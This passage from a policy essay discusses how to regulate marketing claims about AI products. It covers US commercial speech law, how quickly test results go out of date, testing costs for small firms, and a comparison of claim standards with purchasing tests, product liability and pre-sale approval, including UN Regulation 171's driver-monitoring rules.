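Truthful advertising has some constitutional protection in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, a government may ban misleading advertising but needs a substantial interest and a reasonably narrow rule to restrict truthful advertising. Five years later, in *Zauderer*, the court gave governments more room to require sellers to add plain facts that keep an advertisement from misleading people. A duty to publish measured error rates fits *Zauderer* fairly well. A list of forbidden words is more open to challenge, because a company could argue that a forbidden word accurately describes its product. Britain's list may therefore be harder to copy in the United States than California's notice to buyers.

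Test results go out of date quickly, as happened with the legal research tools. A standard could make a claim lapse after a year, or as soon as an update might affect performance. Some software tests are easy to repeat. Once the laboratory has filmed its 400 scenes, it can run version 4.3 on the same footage overnight. It would have to keep the footage secret so that sellers couldn't train on it, and add new scenes from time to time. But a trial with 106,000 women can't be repeated for every update. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions for use to describe any changes to the system and its performance that the maker had planned at the time of the first assessment.

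Small firms can fairly complain about the cost of testing, because they have fewer customers to spread it across. If a proper test costs $100,000, a seller with 1,000 customers pays $100 for each and a seller with ten pays $10,000. The European Union gave a compliance burden "heavier than expected" as one reason for its amendment, and extended some of the Act's relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. But exempting small sellers from testing would be a mistake, because a gun that a detector misses endangers students whatever the size of the company that sold it. A public laboratory would spread the cost better by filming the test scenes once and charging each seller to run its software on them.

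Testing also costs money when buyers do it instead of sellers, and it would have been absurd for each of the hundreds of schools with Evolv's scanners to repeat the same experiment with knives. A trustworthy test also helps an honest small company compete with a larger rival that makes up its figures.

A truthful claim can still lead to careless use, however it is worded. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, covers driver-assistance systems like Autopilot and notes in its introduction that the better such a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. A system truthfully advertised as 99% accurate may therefore be more dangerous than one truthfully advertised as 80% accurate if a person has to catch the remaining mistakes.

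### Other ways to catch the same failures

Purchasing tests, product liability and approval before sale would each have caught some failures in AI products that a standard for marketing claims would have missed.

| Lever | A failure it could have caught | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claim standard | Workado's use of an academic test to sell a detector for marketing copy | The Baltimore County principal who overlooked a cancelled alert |
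| Purchasing test | The late alarms of Epic's sepsis model | The New York transit authority's decision to go ahead after a failed pilot |
| Product liability | The missing safeguards that the plaintiffs alleged in *Benavides* | A melanoma that nobody traces back to the app |
| Approval before sale | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face | A hospital's use of an approved product for something else |

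A purchasing test is the best way to find out whether a product suits a particular building or group of patients. Walking through the cafeteria twenty times with a replica gun would have shown Antioch High School how much of the room the software covered, which no published figure could have shown. But a short test can't measure very low error rates, such as the one in 100,000 that Pieces advertised, and parents choosing a chatbot for a child have no purchasing staff to run a test. Published claims make the test easier to write, because a school can put the seller's own 85% figure into the contract and withhold payment if the software doesn't reach it on site.

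Liability applies after an injury, but the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to fix a product's design as well as its marketing. It has little effect on a company with no money, and US law is still unsettled on how far software counts as a product. An EU directive adopted in 2024 counts software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put that into national law.

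Claim standards could unintentionally weaken liability. Where a court asks what an ordinary consumer would expect, a careful list of limits lowers that expectation, and the company can cite the list when someone gets hurt. California's naming statute avoids this by stating that compliance doesn't reduce a company's duty of care or limit its civil liability. Any claim standard for AI should include the same clause.

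Approval is the only one of these measures that can stop a useless product before anyone relies on it and doesn't need a careful buyer or an injured person to start it. It is slow and expensive, so it makes sense mainly where mistakes are dangerous and hard to notice. It can also cover both a product's design and the claims made about it. UN Regulation 171, which the European Union applies and the United States does not, bars carmakers from misleading customers about a driver-assistance system's capabilities or limits. UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that no regulation can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material they are given.

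So the car must also monitor the driver. Above 10 kilometers an hour, it must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds and strengthen the warning within another three. If he still doesn't respond, it must begin an emergency procedure within another ten seconds. At 62 miles an hour, the speed of the Key Largo crash, a car travels about 140 meters before the first warning is required and about 500 before the emergency procedure must begin. That is too far to prevent every crash, but the protection doesn't depend on what the driver believed when he bought the car.
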